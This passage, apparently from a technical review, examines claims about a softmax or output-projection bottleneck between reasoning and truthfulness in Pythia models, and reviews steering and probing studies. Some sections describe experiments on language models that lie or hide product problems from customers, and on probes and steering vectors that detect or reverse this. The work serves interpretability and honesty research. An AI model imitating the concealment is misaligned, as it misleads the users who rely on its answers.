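| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

On scientific facts, the unpatched lying model was right 4.4% of the time, and the patch recovered 86% of the difference. That figure is probably somewhat too high, since the 50 statements used to select the heads came from the same topic. The patch also worked well for cities, companies and animals. For inventions and elements, the patched model's accuracy stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. Patching in the opposite direction lowered accuracy on every topic, which is good evidence that these heads matter for both honest and dishonest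 answers. *Interpretability of LLM Deception* also reports that a sparse set of layers and heads was responsible for lying in 20 conversational models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

The patch may transfer either the instruction to be honest or the answer itself, because an honest run on the same statement contains both. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by patching from an honest run on a statement with the opposite truth value. The model should then answer the statement in its prompt correctly if the patch transfers the instruction, or give the other statement's answer if the patch transfers the answer.

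The outputs of the honest and lying probes continue to differ long after layer 23, but the patch works best in the few layers just before they diverge. The later layers seem to contain the effects of earlier computation that has already mostly determined whether the model lies.

### Interventions on reasoning

The patching experiment by Biran and colleagues suggests that some two-hop queries fail only because too few layers remain to complete them. Steering and layer removal give less direct evidence, because a model's improvement or failure on a reasoning task can have little to do with its reasoning.

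In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) built a control vector from the residual stream of models working on reasoning tasks, then added it back to the residual stream during later attempts. They tested Mistral-7B-Instruct and several Pythia models on an inductive, a deductive and a mathematical task, and found that the vector could improve performance. The vector may have made the models' reasoning more reliable, or it may have moved them towards the state in which they normally answer that kind of question, including the expected format.

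*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows how large this second effect can be. With the model's weights fixed, vectors added to the residual stream and trained by reinforcement learning nearly matched the gains from training the whole model. The vector at the last layer acted mostly on the first generated token, where it made openings such as "To" and "Step" more likely. No later layers remain to do any reasoning for that token, but a model that starts with "Step" will probably write out a solution, and every further token then passes through all the layers. An intervention at one layer can therefore improve reasoning in others.

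In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped individual layers and measured the effect on later computations and on the output. Skipping a layer in the second half of the stack had a much smaller effect than skipping one in the first half. They also found no evidence that models use more of their depth for questions with more steps. This seems to conflict with the finding by Gromov and colleagues that removing deep layers damages reasoning scores well before it damages MMLU scores.

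Small errors that accumulate over a long answer could explain both results. Suppose removing a layer adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each token. Accuracy on one-token multiple-choice answers would barely change, but only about 37% of 100-token solutions would contain no such mistake. Arithmetic scores could then fall sharply even if the missing layer contributed nothing specific to arithmetic. A researcher could test this by having the model write equally long answers that require no inference, such as copies of a passage, and checking whether these fail as often.

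### Amin's steering test

Amin uses steering to argue that his proposed bottleneck is real and that developers can work around it. He added a difference-in-means truth direction, scaled by a fixed coefficient, a quarter of the way through the layers of three Pythia models. The output changed on 60% of prompts in Pythia-410M, 30% in Pythia-1B and 20% in Pythia-2.8B.

In the abstract, Amin restates the first of these figures as the claim that the vector "corrects 60% of misaligned outputs". But the figure counts changed outputs, which were not necessarily corrected, and it is a percentage of all prompts rather than of those that had a bad answer to begin with. Amin justifies the claim by asserting that every change was an improvement and every unchanged output was already reasonable, but he reports no scoring method for either judgement.

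His two examples, both from Pythia-410M, do not show a correction either. One prompt begins "If all birds can fly and penguins are birds, then", which implies that penguins can fly. Without steering, the output drifts to a trade agreement with Canada. With steering, it describes the Antarctic as a paradise for penguins, which is closer to the topic but still not the conclusion. The other prompt is about what research has shown about regular exercise. The unsteered output covers the heart and weight loss, and the steered output covers atherosclerosis and premature death in patients with high cholesterol. The steered output is more specific, but the unsteered one was not false.

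The only baseline is the unsteered model. Amin does not report results for a random vector, another layer or another strength, and he gives neither a measure of fluency nor the number of prompts. All three percentages are consistent with a set of ten prompts. With ten prompts per model, a difference at least as large as six changed outputs versus two would occur about one time in six even if steering affected both models equally.

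He interprets the decline from 60% to 20% as a sign that the smallest of the three models had the most misalignment to correct. But larger models usually assign a higher probability to their top next token, so adding the same vector should change their output less often, whatever the vector's direction. If hidden states are longer in the larger models, the fixed coefficient could also produce the decline by making the added vector relatively weaker. Adding random vectors of the same length would have tested both possibilities.

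The choice of layer is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Amin writes that the bottleneck is strongest at quarter depth. But in his profile of Pythia-1B, the cosine is high in the early layers and lowest at the last one, and elsewhere he places the bottleneck at the output projection. A vector added after layer 6 of Pythia-410M passes through 18 more layers before it reaches the output projection. Any of those layers could produce the change in the output, so the test would give the same result whether or not the output projection was too narrow.

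### Readable layers and steerable layers

Sadeghi and Becker measured reading and steering at ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For reading, they report the AUROC of the best direction they found at each layer. For steering, they added the difference in means and measured how much this widened the gap in log-likelihood between the correct TruthfulQA answer and the most likely wrong one. An effect of 0.6 multiplies the odds of the correct answer over the most likely wrong one by about 1.8. The table shows seven of the ten depths.

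| Relative depth | Llama: AUROC | Llama: steering | Qwen: AUROC | Qwen: steering | Gemma: AUROC | Gemma: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.874 | 0.063 | 0.821 | 0.014 |
| 0.25 | 0.931 | 0.309 | 0.916 | 0.196 | 0.894 | 0.125 |
| 0.31 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.932 | 0.269 | 0.927 | 0.246 |
| 0.44 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.961 | 0.600 | 0.968 | 0.561 |
| 0.50 | 0.959 | 0.194 | 0.966 | 0.562 | 0.971 | 0.381 |
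| 0.63 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.961 | 0.121 | 0.959 | 0.047 |
| 0.88 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.945 | 0.136 | 0.949 | 0.033 |

Steering peaks slightly earlier than probe AUROC in all three models, but the curves differ much more in shape. In Llama, the AUROC falls only from 0.960 to 0.937 by a depth of 0.88, while the steering effect falls to about 2% of its maximum. Steering is also weak at a depth of 0.13, where probes already do well. At quarter depth, where Amin added his vector, the steering effect was between 22% and 68% of its maximum.

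The effects at different layers are only partly comparable, because Sadeghi and Becker kept the added vector's length constant relative to the hidden state but did not hold the side effect constant. A late layer might allow a larger vector for the same side effect. The effect also depends on the vector's direction. At a depth of 0.63 in Qwen, another direction had 2.4 times the effect of the difference in means, though this would still be only about half of the peak effect.

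Steering can work at late layers. When Sadeghi and Becker steered towards positive sentiment, the effect in Llama and Qwen was largest at the deepest layer they tested. They measured it by comparing the probabilities of next words such as "great" and "terrible", which a vector added at a late layer can raise or lower almost directly through the output projection. Truth has no such fixed list of words, because the correct answer is different for every question, which is probably why a truth vector needs more layers after it.

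Even within one layer, the best direction for reading is not the best for steering. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu ,$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma$ describes how hidden states vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ gives little weight to dimensions that vary for reasons unrelated to truth, which helps a probe. A very large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in means. At a depth of 0.44, the best probe for truth moved the answers only 21–64% as far as the difference in means did at the same side effect. The same pattern appears in the results of Li and colleagues, whose probe weights steered much less well than the difference in means.

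Glover's *Caught and Corrected* reports a wider gap between reading and steering for deception. Glover gave three Gemma models and Llama-3.3-70B scenarios in which they had a reason to hide a problem, and built a difference-in-means direction from the replies in which they hid it without being told to. Depending on the model, the direction could detect deception at between 17 and 60 layers, but steering with it could restore honesty at only 3 to 9 layers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering worked in two narrow bands around layers 14 and 16. At a suitable layer in each model, steering raised the share of honest replies from 0–7% to 77–99%, even though the prompt told the model to keep the problem hidden. Adding an instruction to be honest produced only 1–11% honest replies.

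The exact layer counts depend on how well a probe or vector must work for a layer to be included, and Glover's post gives no threshold for either. He checked coherence, and in Gemma-3-4B a strength of 1.2 gave usable replies while 2.0 produced repetitive nonsense, but he does not compare his vectors with random ones. Some of the honesty may also be overcorrection. In one scenario, where a battery loses about 40% of its capacity in six months, the steered model's reply to the customer was that it "degrades completely" and that nobody could fix it. The automated grader rated this reply as fully honest. The direction may therefore represent admitting to problems more than being accurate.

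In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) used a probe to detect deception across model families, with an average AUROC of 0.933, but could not steer it. Adding the deception direction to honest runs produced no coherent lies in eight attempts, and subtracting it from deceptive runs did not restore the truth in any of eight more. If the usable range of layers and steering strengths is as narrow as Glover found, such a small test could easily have missed it.

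*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotion, makes the strongest claim that reading and steering work best at different layers. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes worked best at the last of the 28 layers, but adding a vector for joy there had no more effect than adding a random one. Adding it at four earlier layers had 26 times the effect, though this compares four additions with one. A single addition at layer 18 had about seven times the effect, with a confidence interval that just included zero. Across three models, the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for reading ranged from 29% to 100%.

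The best layers for reading and steering are therefore sometimes close together, but a probe curve is a poor guide to where steering will work. The curve for truth is nearly flat over more than half of the network, while steering works in only part of that range, mostly between about a quarter and half of the depth in these experiments. This is probably because the vector must be added after the model has begun to represent the statement's meaning but before later layers have determined the answer.

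## What theory says about the output projection as a bottleneck

Amin's explanation for the last layers starts from the plausible idea that Pythia-1B cannot have separate output weights for arithmetic and health questions, because it uses the same output projection for every prompt. Amin argues that even if the model's layers represent reasoning and truthfulness in compatible ways, it may be unable to express both capabilities in its output if it already needs all 2,048 directions of its hidden state to tell other tokens apart. Its score on one would then fall as its score on the other rises.

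Theorists have proved two limits that resemble Amin's bottleneck, one on the probabilities a model can produce and one on the training signal its layers receive. Amin calls his bottleneck an analogue of the limit on probabilities. But both proofs are about tokens, not capabilities, so applying either to benchmark scores or cosine similarities requires further argument.

### The rank limit

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, proved the limit on probabilities. Take $N$ contexts and stack their final hidden states as the rows of a matrix $H$ with $d$ columns. Let $W$ be the output projection, which also has $d$ columns. The scores for all contexts are then

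$$Z = HW^\top .$$

The rank of a matrix is the number of its rows that are linearly independent. Every row of $Z$ is a weighted sum of the $d$ columns of $W$, so the rank of $Z$ is at most $d$. To turn scores into log-probabilities, the softmax subtracts a single number $c_i$ from all the scores in row $i$:

$$\log P = HW^\top - c\,\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

The subtracted matrix has rank 1, so $\log P$ has rank at most $d+1$. If the language's true log-probability matrix has a higher rank, the model must get the distribution wrong in at least one context, however powerful its layers are.

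A model with $d = 1$ and three tokens shows how this happens. Let the tokens be "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid", and let three prompts ask for the capitals of France, Italy and Spain. The model should give the right city a probability of 0.8 and each of the others 0.1. The matrix of these log-probabilities has rank 3, but the model can reach only rank 2. With output weights of 1, 0 and −1, its one-number hidden state $h$ produces these probabilities:

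| $h$ | Paris | Rome | Madrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| −2 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.87 |

The score for "Rome" always lies between the other two scores, so "Rome" can never be the single most likely token. Different weights would only put a different city in the middle. The model fails on Italy because the same three weights must also give the right answers for France and Spain. This is the closest thing in the theorem to two capabilities competing at the output.

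A second dimension solves the problem. The three output rows can sit 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1, with the hidden state pointing in the same direction as the correct city's row. If the hidden state has length 1.39, the scores are 1.39, −0.69 and −0.69, which give probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

Nobody can observe the true matrix for real language, so its rank is a matter of conjecture. Yang and colleagues argue that the rank is high because the next word depends so much on context. For example, "North" is often followed by "Korea" in international news, but seldom in a textbook on American history. They also trained recurrent networks that average several softmax distributions, which removes the rank limit. This lowered perplexity on a standard news corpus from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters.

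### What the rank limit leaves possible

The rank limit does not mean that the output projection discards part of the hidden state. If the $d$ columns of $W$ are linearly independent, as one would expect in a trained matrix with far more rows than columns, two different hidden states always give different scores. One could even recover the hidden state from the scores $z$:

$$h = (W^\top W)^{-1}W^\top z .$$

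The softmax can then remove information along at most one direction of the hidden state. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a change in the hidden state that raises all the scores equally does not affect the output.

In *OPRD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the output layer as a much more destructive bottleneck. They train a small model to match a larger one's hidden states instead of its next-token probabilities, arguing that the probabilities constrain only $d$ quantities per token. But the last hidden state has only $d$ numbers, so $d$ independent constraints are enough to determine it. Their argument is stronger for earlier layers, whose states cannot in general be worked out from the output. They also point out that very different hidden states can give nearly the same probabilities. This happens if $W$ stretches some directions far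 less than others, because a large difference along a weakly stretched direction barely changes any score.

Such weak directions are probably the best remaining argument that information is lost at the output. They depend on training as well as on the width of $W$, and a wide projection can have them too. The model also doesn't have to express everything in one token. Attention gives later tokens access to the intermediate hidden states of earlier tokens, including information that never affected the earlier tokens' scores.

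The rank limit is also much weaker for the most likely token than for the full distribution. Godey and Artzi (2026) prove in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to give the right top token any required probability, to arbitrary precision, for a vocabulary of any size. As in the example with three cities, they place all output rows on a circle and point the hidden state at the desired token's row, and the length of the hidden state sets the probability.

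This proof shows what is possible in principle, but no practical model could work this way. With 50,304 rows evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring rows are so close together that the hidden state would need a length of about 89 million to make one token twice as likely as the token in the neighbouring row. In 2,048 dimensions, the rows can be nearly perpendicular to one another, so a hidden state of ordinary length is enough.

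Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, extend the result to the $m$ most likely tokens. They show that even a random projection can give accurate probabilities for all of these tokens for fairly large $m$, and they question whether the softmax bottleneck restricts large models much. Their result may not fully cover TruthfulQA, because the model there ranks given answers, and some words in those answers may be far down its list of likely tokens.

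The arrangement of the rows can rule out some distributions at any width. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose output rows tend to form a parallelogram. If they do so exactly, the rows for "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those for "queen" and "man", and therefore

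$$p_{\text{king}}\,p_{\text{woman}} = p_{\text{queen}}\,p_{\text{man}} .$$

If the output embeddings of "king", "man", "woman" and "queen" form a parallelogram with "king" and "woman" at opposite corners, the model cannot give both of those words a probability above one quarter. If it did, the probabilities of "queen" and "man" would have to add up to more than one half, and the total would exceed 1. Adding dimensions helps only if the trained embeddings no longer form a parallelogram.

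This kind of conflict arises only when both words should be likely in the same context. HellaSwag and TruthfulQA use separate prompts, each with its own hidden states, so a model never has to give a reasoning answer and a truthful answer in the same token. The rank limit could explain Amin's benchmark scores only if the two sets of prompts needed incompatible output rows, as the three cities do in one dimension, and Amin has not shown that they do.

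### What the projection does to a cosine

Amin's main evidence at the output is a change in cosine similarity, which the rank limit does not predict. The dot product of two projected vectors is $(Wu)\cdot(Wv) = u^\top W^\top W v$, so their cosine is

$$\cos(Wu, Wv) = \frac{u^\top W^\top W\,v}{\sqrt{u^\top W^\top W\,u}\;\sqrt{v^\top W^\top W\,v}} .$$

Measuring similarity after the projection is therefore the same as measuring it in the original space with some directions stretched and others shrunk. The table starts from the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1).

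| Change | Resulting vectors | Cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 1) and (3, −1) | 0.80 | 2 |
| Second axis doubled | (3, 2) and (3, −2) | 0.38 | 2 |
| First axis doubled | (6, 1) and (6, −1) | 0.95 | 2 |
| Second axis removed | (3, 0) and (3, 0) | 1.00 | 1 |
| First axis removed | (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1.00 | 1 |

A change in the cosine between two vectors does not show that capacity was lost. Doubling the vectors' values along one axis can raise or lower the cosine a great deal, but it removes no information, because halving those values restores the original vectors. Removing an axis does lose information, but it can also move the cosine either way.

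A narrow projection can also leave cosines unchanged. If the columns of $W$ are perpendicular and equally long, then $W^\top W$ is a multiple of the identity matrix and every cosine stays the same. This is possible for a 50,304 by 2 matrix as well as a 50,304 by 2,048 one.

Amin reports that the cosine between reasoning and truthfulness in Pythia-1B falls from 0.725 before the output projection to 0.639 after it, and calls this a 12% compression loss. The 12% is the relative change in the cosine, not a share of the model's information. For two vectors that mirror each other like those in the table, stretching the second axis about 18% more than the first would produce this drop. If the first axis is the shared component of the hidden states and the second is what distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, the projection would have made the distinction larger relative to the shared component.

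Cosines between score vectors also change when the same number is added to every score, even though the probabilities stay the same. For example, the scores (1, 0, −1) and (−1, 0, 1) have a cosine of −1, but adding 10 to each score gives (11, 10, 9) and (9, 10, 11), whose cosine is 0.99. Researchers comparing scores should therefore subtract each vector's mean first, or compare the probabilities directly.

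### The gradient limit

The output projection also matters during training. Let $p$ be the predicted probabilities for one token and $y$ a vector with 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others. The gradient of the usual training loss with respect to the scores is $p - y$, and its gradient with respect to the last hidden state is

$$g_h = W^\top (p - y).$$

The error has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, but the layers below receive only the $d$ numbers in $g_h$. Any part of the error that is orthogonal to every column of $W$ has no effect on those layers.

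In the one-dimensional example, suppose the correct answer is "Rome" and $h = 0$. The three errors are 1/3, −2/3 and 1/3. Their sum, weighted by 1, 0 and −1, is zero, so the hidden state receives no correction even though the model gives "Rome" a probability of only 1/3.

Godey and Artzi call this a gradient bottleneck and argue that it slows learning even when a model is wide enough to express the right answers. One training step changes both $H$ and $W$, but together these changes can alter the score matrix only by a matrix of rank at most $2d$. The change that would reduce the loss fastest is proportional to the error matrix. Godey and Artzi prove that the error matrix has a rank close to the vocabulary size if most tokens occur somewhere as the only observed continuation of a context, as "earth" might after "down-to-". For Pythia-1B, a training step can therefore use at most 4,096 of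 a possible 50,303 directions.

The rank alone doesn't show how much of the signal is missing, so the researchers measured it in GPT-2 and in Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models. The part of the score gradient that does not reach the hidden state was 95–99% as long as the whole gradient. The surviving part is more than 1–5% as long as the whole, because the two parts are perpendicular and their lengths combine by Pythagoras' theorem. If the lost part is 98% as long as the whole gradient, the surviving part is about 20% as long.

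A randomly oriented projection of Pythia-1B's size would let through about the same amount of the gradient, $\sqrt{2048/50304}$, or 20%. The cosine between the surviving gradient and the full one was mostly between 0.1 and 0.3, which is also expected by chance. The reported losses therefore mainly reflect the ratio of width to vocabulary size. Still, a better-oriented projection could lose much less, because fewer than 1,000 directions were enough to reproduce 70% of the gradient in Pythia-1B, and the model has 2,048.

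Murugan (2026) objects in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* that the model as a whole does not lose the missing part. The gradient for the output projection is $(p-y)h^\top$, which uses the complete error. In the example, if $h = 1$ and "Rome" is correct, the training step raises the weight for "Rome" and lowers those for "Paris" and "Madrid". Repeated steps could move "Rome" out of the middle, which no change in the hidden state could do.

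Murugan also points out that a hidden state of $d$ numbers can change in only $d$ independent ways. For small changes, $W^\top(p-y)$ is already the exact gradient, so sending more of the error back to the same hidden state could not give it a better direction. Godey and Artzi's argument is more convincing as a claim about designs that give the error additional routes into the network. Their later paper, *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), adds a second output head that points to an earlier position in the text and copies the token there. This lets the error also reach the final hidden states of those earlier positions without passing through $W$.

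An alternative output layer could remove one limit without removing the other. The averaged softmaxes of the 2017 paper remove the rank limit on probabilities, but the gradient must still pass back through a hidden state of width $d$, whatever function turns that state into scores.

### How training shapes the last layers

The gradient formula suggests why late hidden states change as they do. Written with a minus sign, because training moves against the gradient, it becomes

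$$-g_h = w_y - \sum_v p_v\, w_v ,$$

where $w_v$ is the output row for token $v$ and $w_y$ the row for the correct one. Leaving aside the final normalisation, each step moves the last hidden state towards the row of the correct next token and away from the average of all rows, weighted by their probabilities. Prompts with different next tokens should therefore move apart near the output, whatever the width of the model, and this alone could produce the fall in Amin's cosine.

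The gradient limit alone doesn't distinguish the last layer from earlier ones, because the residual stream also carries the same vector $g_h$ directly to earlier layers, where it adds to the gradient that comes through later layers. But no layer follows the last one, so its output has to match the rows of $W$, while earlier layers can use any format that later layers can convert.

Word frequencies affect the rows of the output projection. For a rare token, $y_v$ is zero in nearly every context, so almost every training step moves its row by a small multiple of $-h$. Because hidden states share a large component, these steps push the rows of all rare tokens in roughly the same direction. This fits a 2019 finding by Gao and colleagues, cited by Godey and Artzi, that output rows tend to gather in a narrow cone. When most rows have a common part, the projection stretches the shared component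 of the hidden states, which raises the cosine between score vectors. The softmax cancels much of this effect because most scores shift together.

In *Why do small language models underperform?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) studied small models whose performance drops late in training and then levels off. They attribute this to the softmax bottleneck, and report that models with fewer than about 1,000 hidden dimensions tend to develop degenerate representations at that stage.

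Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, with widths of 512 and 768, are below this threshold, and they are the two models in which Amin's cosine rises with depth. Hidden states that concentrate in a few directions would produce such a rise. Pythia-1B is twice as wide as the threshold, and its cosine falls. If this kind of degeneration explains any of Amin's profiles, it is probably those of the two smallest models, not the one he attributes to a bottleneck.

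### What each version predicts

Experiments can distinguish the three explanations by changing the width, the vocabulary size or the amount of training while keeping everything else the same. Amin doesn't state a prediction for vocabulary size, but his argument about lack of room implies one.

| Change | Rank limit | Gradient limit | Amin's hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider hidden state | Better full distributions, with little change in the top token | Faster learning, even of tasks that a narrow model could express | Less conflict between reasoning and truthfulness |
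| Larger vocabulary | A worse fit if the new tokens raise the rank the model needs | Slower learning | More conflict |
| Longer training | Error levels off above the lowest possible value | Learning continues, but slowly | Less conflict once the projection has adapted to the layers |

Neither theorem is specific to truthfulness. A shortage of dimensions should also harm other abilities that depend on fine distinctions between tokens, and a weak training signal should slow learning in general. Amin finds a conflict only with TruthfulQA, so he would need to explain why truthfulness suffers first. A model with limited capacity might favour popular misconceptions because they are more common in its training text, but limited capacity anywhere in the model, not only at the output, could have that effect.

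Comparing Pythia models also helps separate the effect of width from that of overall size. Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B have the same width and nearly the same vocabulary, so both theorems put the same limit on them. When Godey and Artzi measured how much an update to the hidden states reduced the loss, the curves for these two models were almost identical. If a narrow output causes the negative benchmark coupling in Pythia-1B, Pythia-1.4B should be about equally affected. Pythia-410M is half as wide and should be affected more, yet Amin reports that its output projection increases the cosine instead of reducing it.

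Amin explains this exception by timing. In his account, small models keep reasoning and truthfulness in separate directions, and larger ones merge them. At the critical size, he writes, the directions have already merged in the hidden states, but the projection was trained while they were still separate. This explanation treats separate models as if they were one growing model. EleutherAI trained each Pythia model from its own random starting weights and trained the output projection together with the layers, so the projection in Pythia-1B was never trained on the hidden states of a smaller model.

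The timing account could still be right if, within a single training run of Pythia-1B, the directions for reasoning and truthfulness merge in the layers first and the output projection adapts to the change later. Godey and Artzi found that the share of the gradient lost at the output stays nearly constant through most of the training of a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so the gradient limit gives no reason to expect such a delay at any particular point. Researchers could look for the delay in the intermediate checkpoints that EleutherAI has published for every Pythia model.

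## Experiments on the output projection and late layers

The rank limit and the gradient limit concern tokens, not capabilities, so Amin needs experiments to show that a narrow output projection makes reasoning and truthfulness compete. In one experiment, he compares reasoning and truthfulness prompts before and after the output projection. In another, he divides benchmark scores by model width and checks whether they still correlate negatively. Other researchers have tested the effect of width more directly by training models with narrower output projections, but they measured general performance rather than truthfulness.

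### Amin's measurement at the projection

Amin measured the cosine between reasoning and truthfulness in three Pythia models, first in the hidden states and then after the output projection.

| Model | Width | Change in cosine at the output projection |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | +0.15 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,048 | −0.086 (from 0.725 to 0.639) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | +0.15 |

He then replaced Pythia-1B's output projection with a wider map, without retraining, and got a cosine of 0.805. He calls this a direct intervention on the bottleneck and concludes that Pythia-1B has too few output dimensions, rather than a learned conflict between the two capabilities.

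This conclusion depends on how he built the wider map, which he describes only as wider. The hidden states of Pythia-1B have 2,048 entries, so a projection with more input columns would not fit them. A researcher could use the output projection of Pythia-2.8B and pad the hidden states with 512 zeros, but the extra columns would then have no effect, and the other 2,048 would come from a model with unrelated hidden states. The map could instead have random weights and a large number of outputs, but such a map leaves cosines almost unchanged. With 4,096 outputs, the result would nearly always be within 0.02 of 0.725, so random weights cannot explain 0.805 either.

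A linear map cannot have more independent outputs than inputs, so Amin's replacement has a rank of at most 2,048, however it was built. The original projection presumably has that rank already. The replacement can therefore only have stretched some directions more and others less, which a map of the original width could also do. If the original projection had removed a signal that the wider map preserved, the cosine should have returned to about 0.725, its value in the hidden states, but it was 0.805. To show that width matters, Amin would have to apply several differently built maps of each width and find that the wide ones consistently give higher cosines.

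Amin also uses the drop from 0.725 to 0.639 to argue against Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. Reasoning and truthfulness could be positively related within each model but negatively related across model sizes. Amin's argument is that the drop occurs within a single model, on identical prompts. But the cosine is clearly positive both before and after the projection, while the benchmark coupling he wants to explain is −0.64. The sign changes somewhere between the cosine within one model and the comparison of scores across models, as it would under Simpson's paradox.

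The starting value of 0.725 is also puzzling, because the lowest cosine in the same model's depth profile is 0.814. The final normalisation, which comes between the last hidden state and the output projection, could account for the difference. In that case the normalisation lowered the cosine by 0.089, slightly more than the projection did, so a narrow projection would explain only about half of the total fall. The number of prompts could matter too. If the prompts have only the shared component in common, averaging over about 10 per class instead of 16 is enough to lower the cosine from 0.814 to 0.725.

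### Whether the projection lags behind the layers

A lack of width does not explain the loss in Pythia-1B, since the narrower Pythia-410M shows none. Amin replies that the output projection in Pythia-1B lags behind hidden states in which the reasoning and truthfulness signals have already merged.

If this is right, the problem in Pythia-1B is an outdated output projection, and a researcher could correct it without adding width by freezing the layers and continuing to train only the projection on the original data. With fixed hidden states, the training loss is a convex function of the projection's weights, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. If the projection is outdated, this training should raise the cosine measured after the projection and the TruthfulQA score without lowering the HellaSwag score. If the problem is instead that 2,048 dimensions are too few, the cosine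 and the TruthfulQA score should not change much.

To look for the lag in the published training checkpoints, the researcher would measure the cosine before and after the projection at each checkpoint and see whether the pre-projection cosine rises first. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues tracked effective rank through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and OLMo models with one to seven billion. They found three phases, beginning with a rapid collapse of the representations. Because the geometry changes this much during training, the researcher would also have to track a pair of unrelated prompt classes, or she might mistake an ordinary phase of training for the merging of reasoning and truthfulness.

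Larger models are a problem for the hypothesis with or without a lag. Amin cites the rise in OPT's internal coupling up to 13 billion parameters as evidence that wider models resolve the bottleneck. But he also reports much weaker coupling in OPT-30B, OPT-66B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, all of which have at least 7,168 dimensions, compared with 5,120 in OPT-13B. He treats the fall as a second transition with its own dynamics, but once coupling can both rise and fall with width, the rise in OPT no longer supports the claim that width relieves a bottleneck.

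### Dividing scores by width

Amin's other test uses only benchmark scores. He divides each score by the model's width relative to Pythia-70M, which has 512 dimensions. Scores for Pythia-70M stay the same, those for Pythia-1B shrink to a quarter, and those for Pythia-12B shrink to a tenth. After this scaling, the negative correlation between HellaSwag and TruthfulQA disappears in every family he tested, which he takes as support for the output bottleneck.

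The division can produce this result by itself. Suppose three models with these widths have the following invented scores.

| Width | Divisor | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning, divided | Truthfulness, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 30 | 25 | 30 | 25 |
| 2,048 | 4 | 45 | 23 | 11.25 | 5.75 |
| 5,120 | 10 | 65 | 21 | 6.5 | 2.1 |

The correlation between the reasoning and truthfulness scores is −0.997 before division and +0.999 after. Across the three models, the original reasoning scores roughly double and the original truthfulness scores fall by a sixth, but the divisor grows tenfold, so both divided scores fall steeply. The correlation between the divided scores mostly reflects their shared divisor. It would still be +0.999 if all three models had an original truthfulness score of exactly 25.

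Amin counts the result as evidence despite his own warning about this risk. He also says that his claim would be weakened if this test failed in a new model family. The test is very unlikely to fail, whether or not he is right about the output projection, because benchmark scores rarely grow as fast as width. Dividing by parameter count, or by anything else that grows quickly with model size, would remove the negative correlation just as well.

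Within a family like Pythia, wider models usually also have more parameters and more layers, so even a better statistical analysis of their scores cannot fully separate the effects of these differences. To isolate the effect of output width, researchers have to train models that differ only in that width.

### From small-model saturation to controlled training

Before Amin's paper, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot argued in 2024 that a narrow output projection harms small models. They used this idea to explain saturation, the drop in small models' performance late in training. If saturation also lowers the TruthfulQA scores of Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, these models should have scored better at an earlier checkpoint.

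Comparing small and large models cannot isolate the output, however. As Godey and Artzi point out, a researcher who varies the hidden width must also change either the size of the model or its number of layers. They avoided this by giving eight models the same six layers, based on the Llama 3 design and 4,096 dimensions wide, and restricting only the output projection. They built it from two matrices,

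$$W = AB ,$$

where $B$ reduces the 4,096 entries of the hidden state to $D$ numbers and $A$ turns those into 49,152 scores. $D$ ranged from 32 to 4,096, doubling each time. They trained each model on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text.

Every increase in $D$ improved the models. The model with $D = 4{,}096$ needed 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the model with $D = 32$ had after all 11 billion, so it trained about 16 times as fast. The models ranged from 1.8 to 2 billion parameters, but Godey and Artzi argue convincingly that this difference is too small to explain such large gaps.

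This is good evidence that a narrow output projection slows learning, and the gaps continue up to the largest size tested. The effect does not stop suddenly at a particular width, as it might if the projection caused a sharp change between Pythia-1B and larger models. The effect near the width of Pythia-1B is also modest. Doubling $D$ from 2,048 to 4,096 raised the average score on downstream benchmarks by 0.55. Amin's hypothesis requires truthfulness to gain more than reasoning, and an average cannot show whether it did.

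Godey and Artzi attribute the slower learning to the gradient bottleneck. To separate this bottleneck from the limit on what a model can express, they invented SpamLang, a language in which every text repeats one randomly chosen symbol. A transformer can express this rule easily at any vocabulary size. They trained a model with 576 dimensions on 41 million tokens, using vocabularies from 1,024 to 131,072 symbols. Learning became harder as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabulary the model failed to learn the rule at every learning rate they tried, even though each symbol occurred about 300 times.

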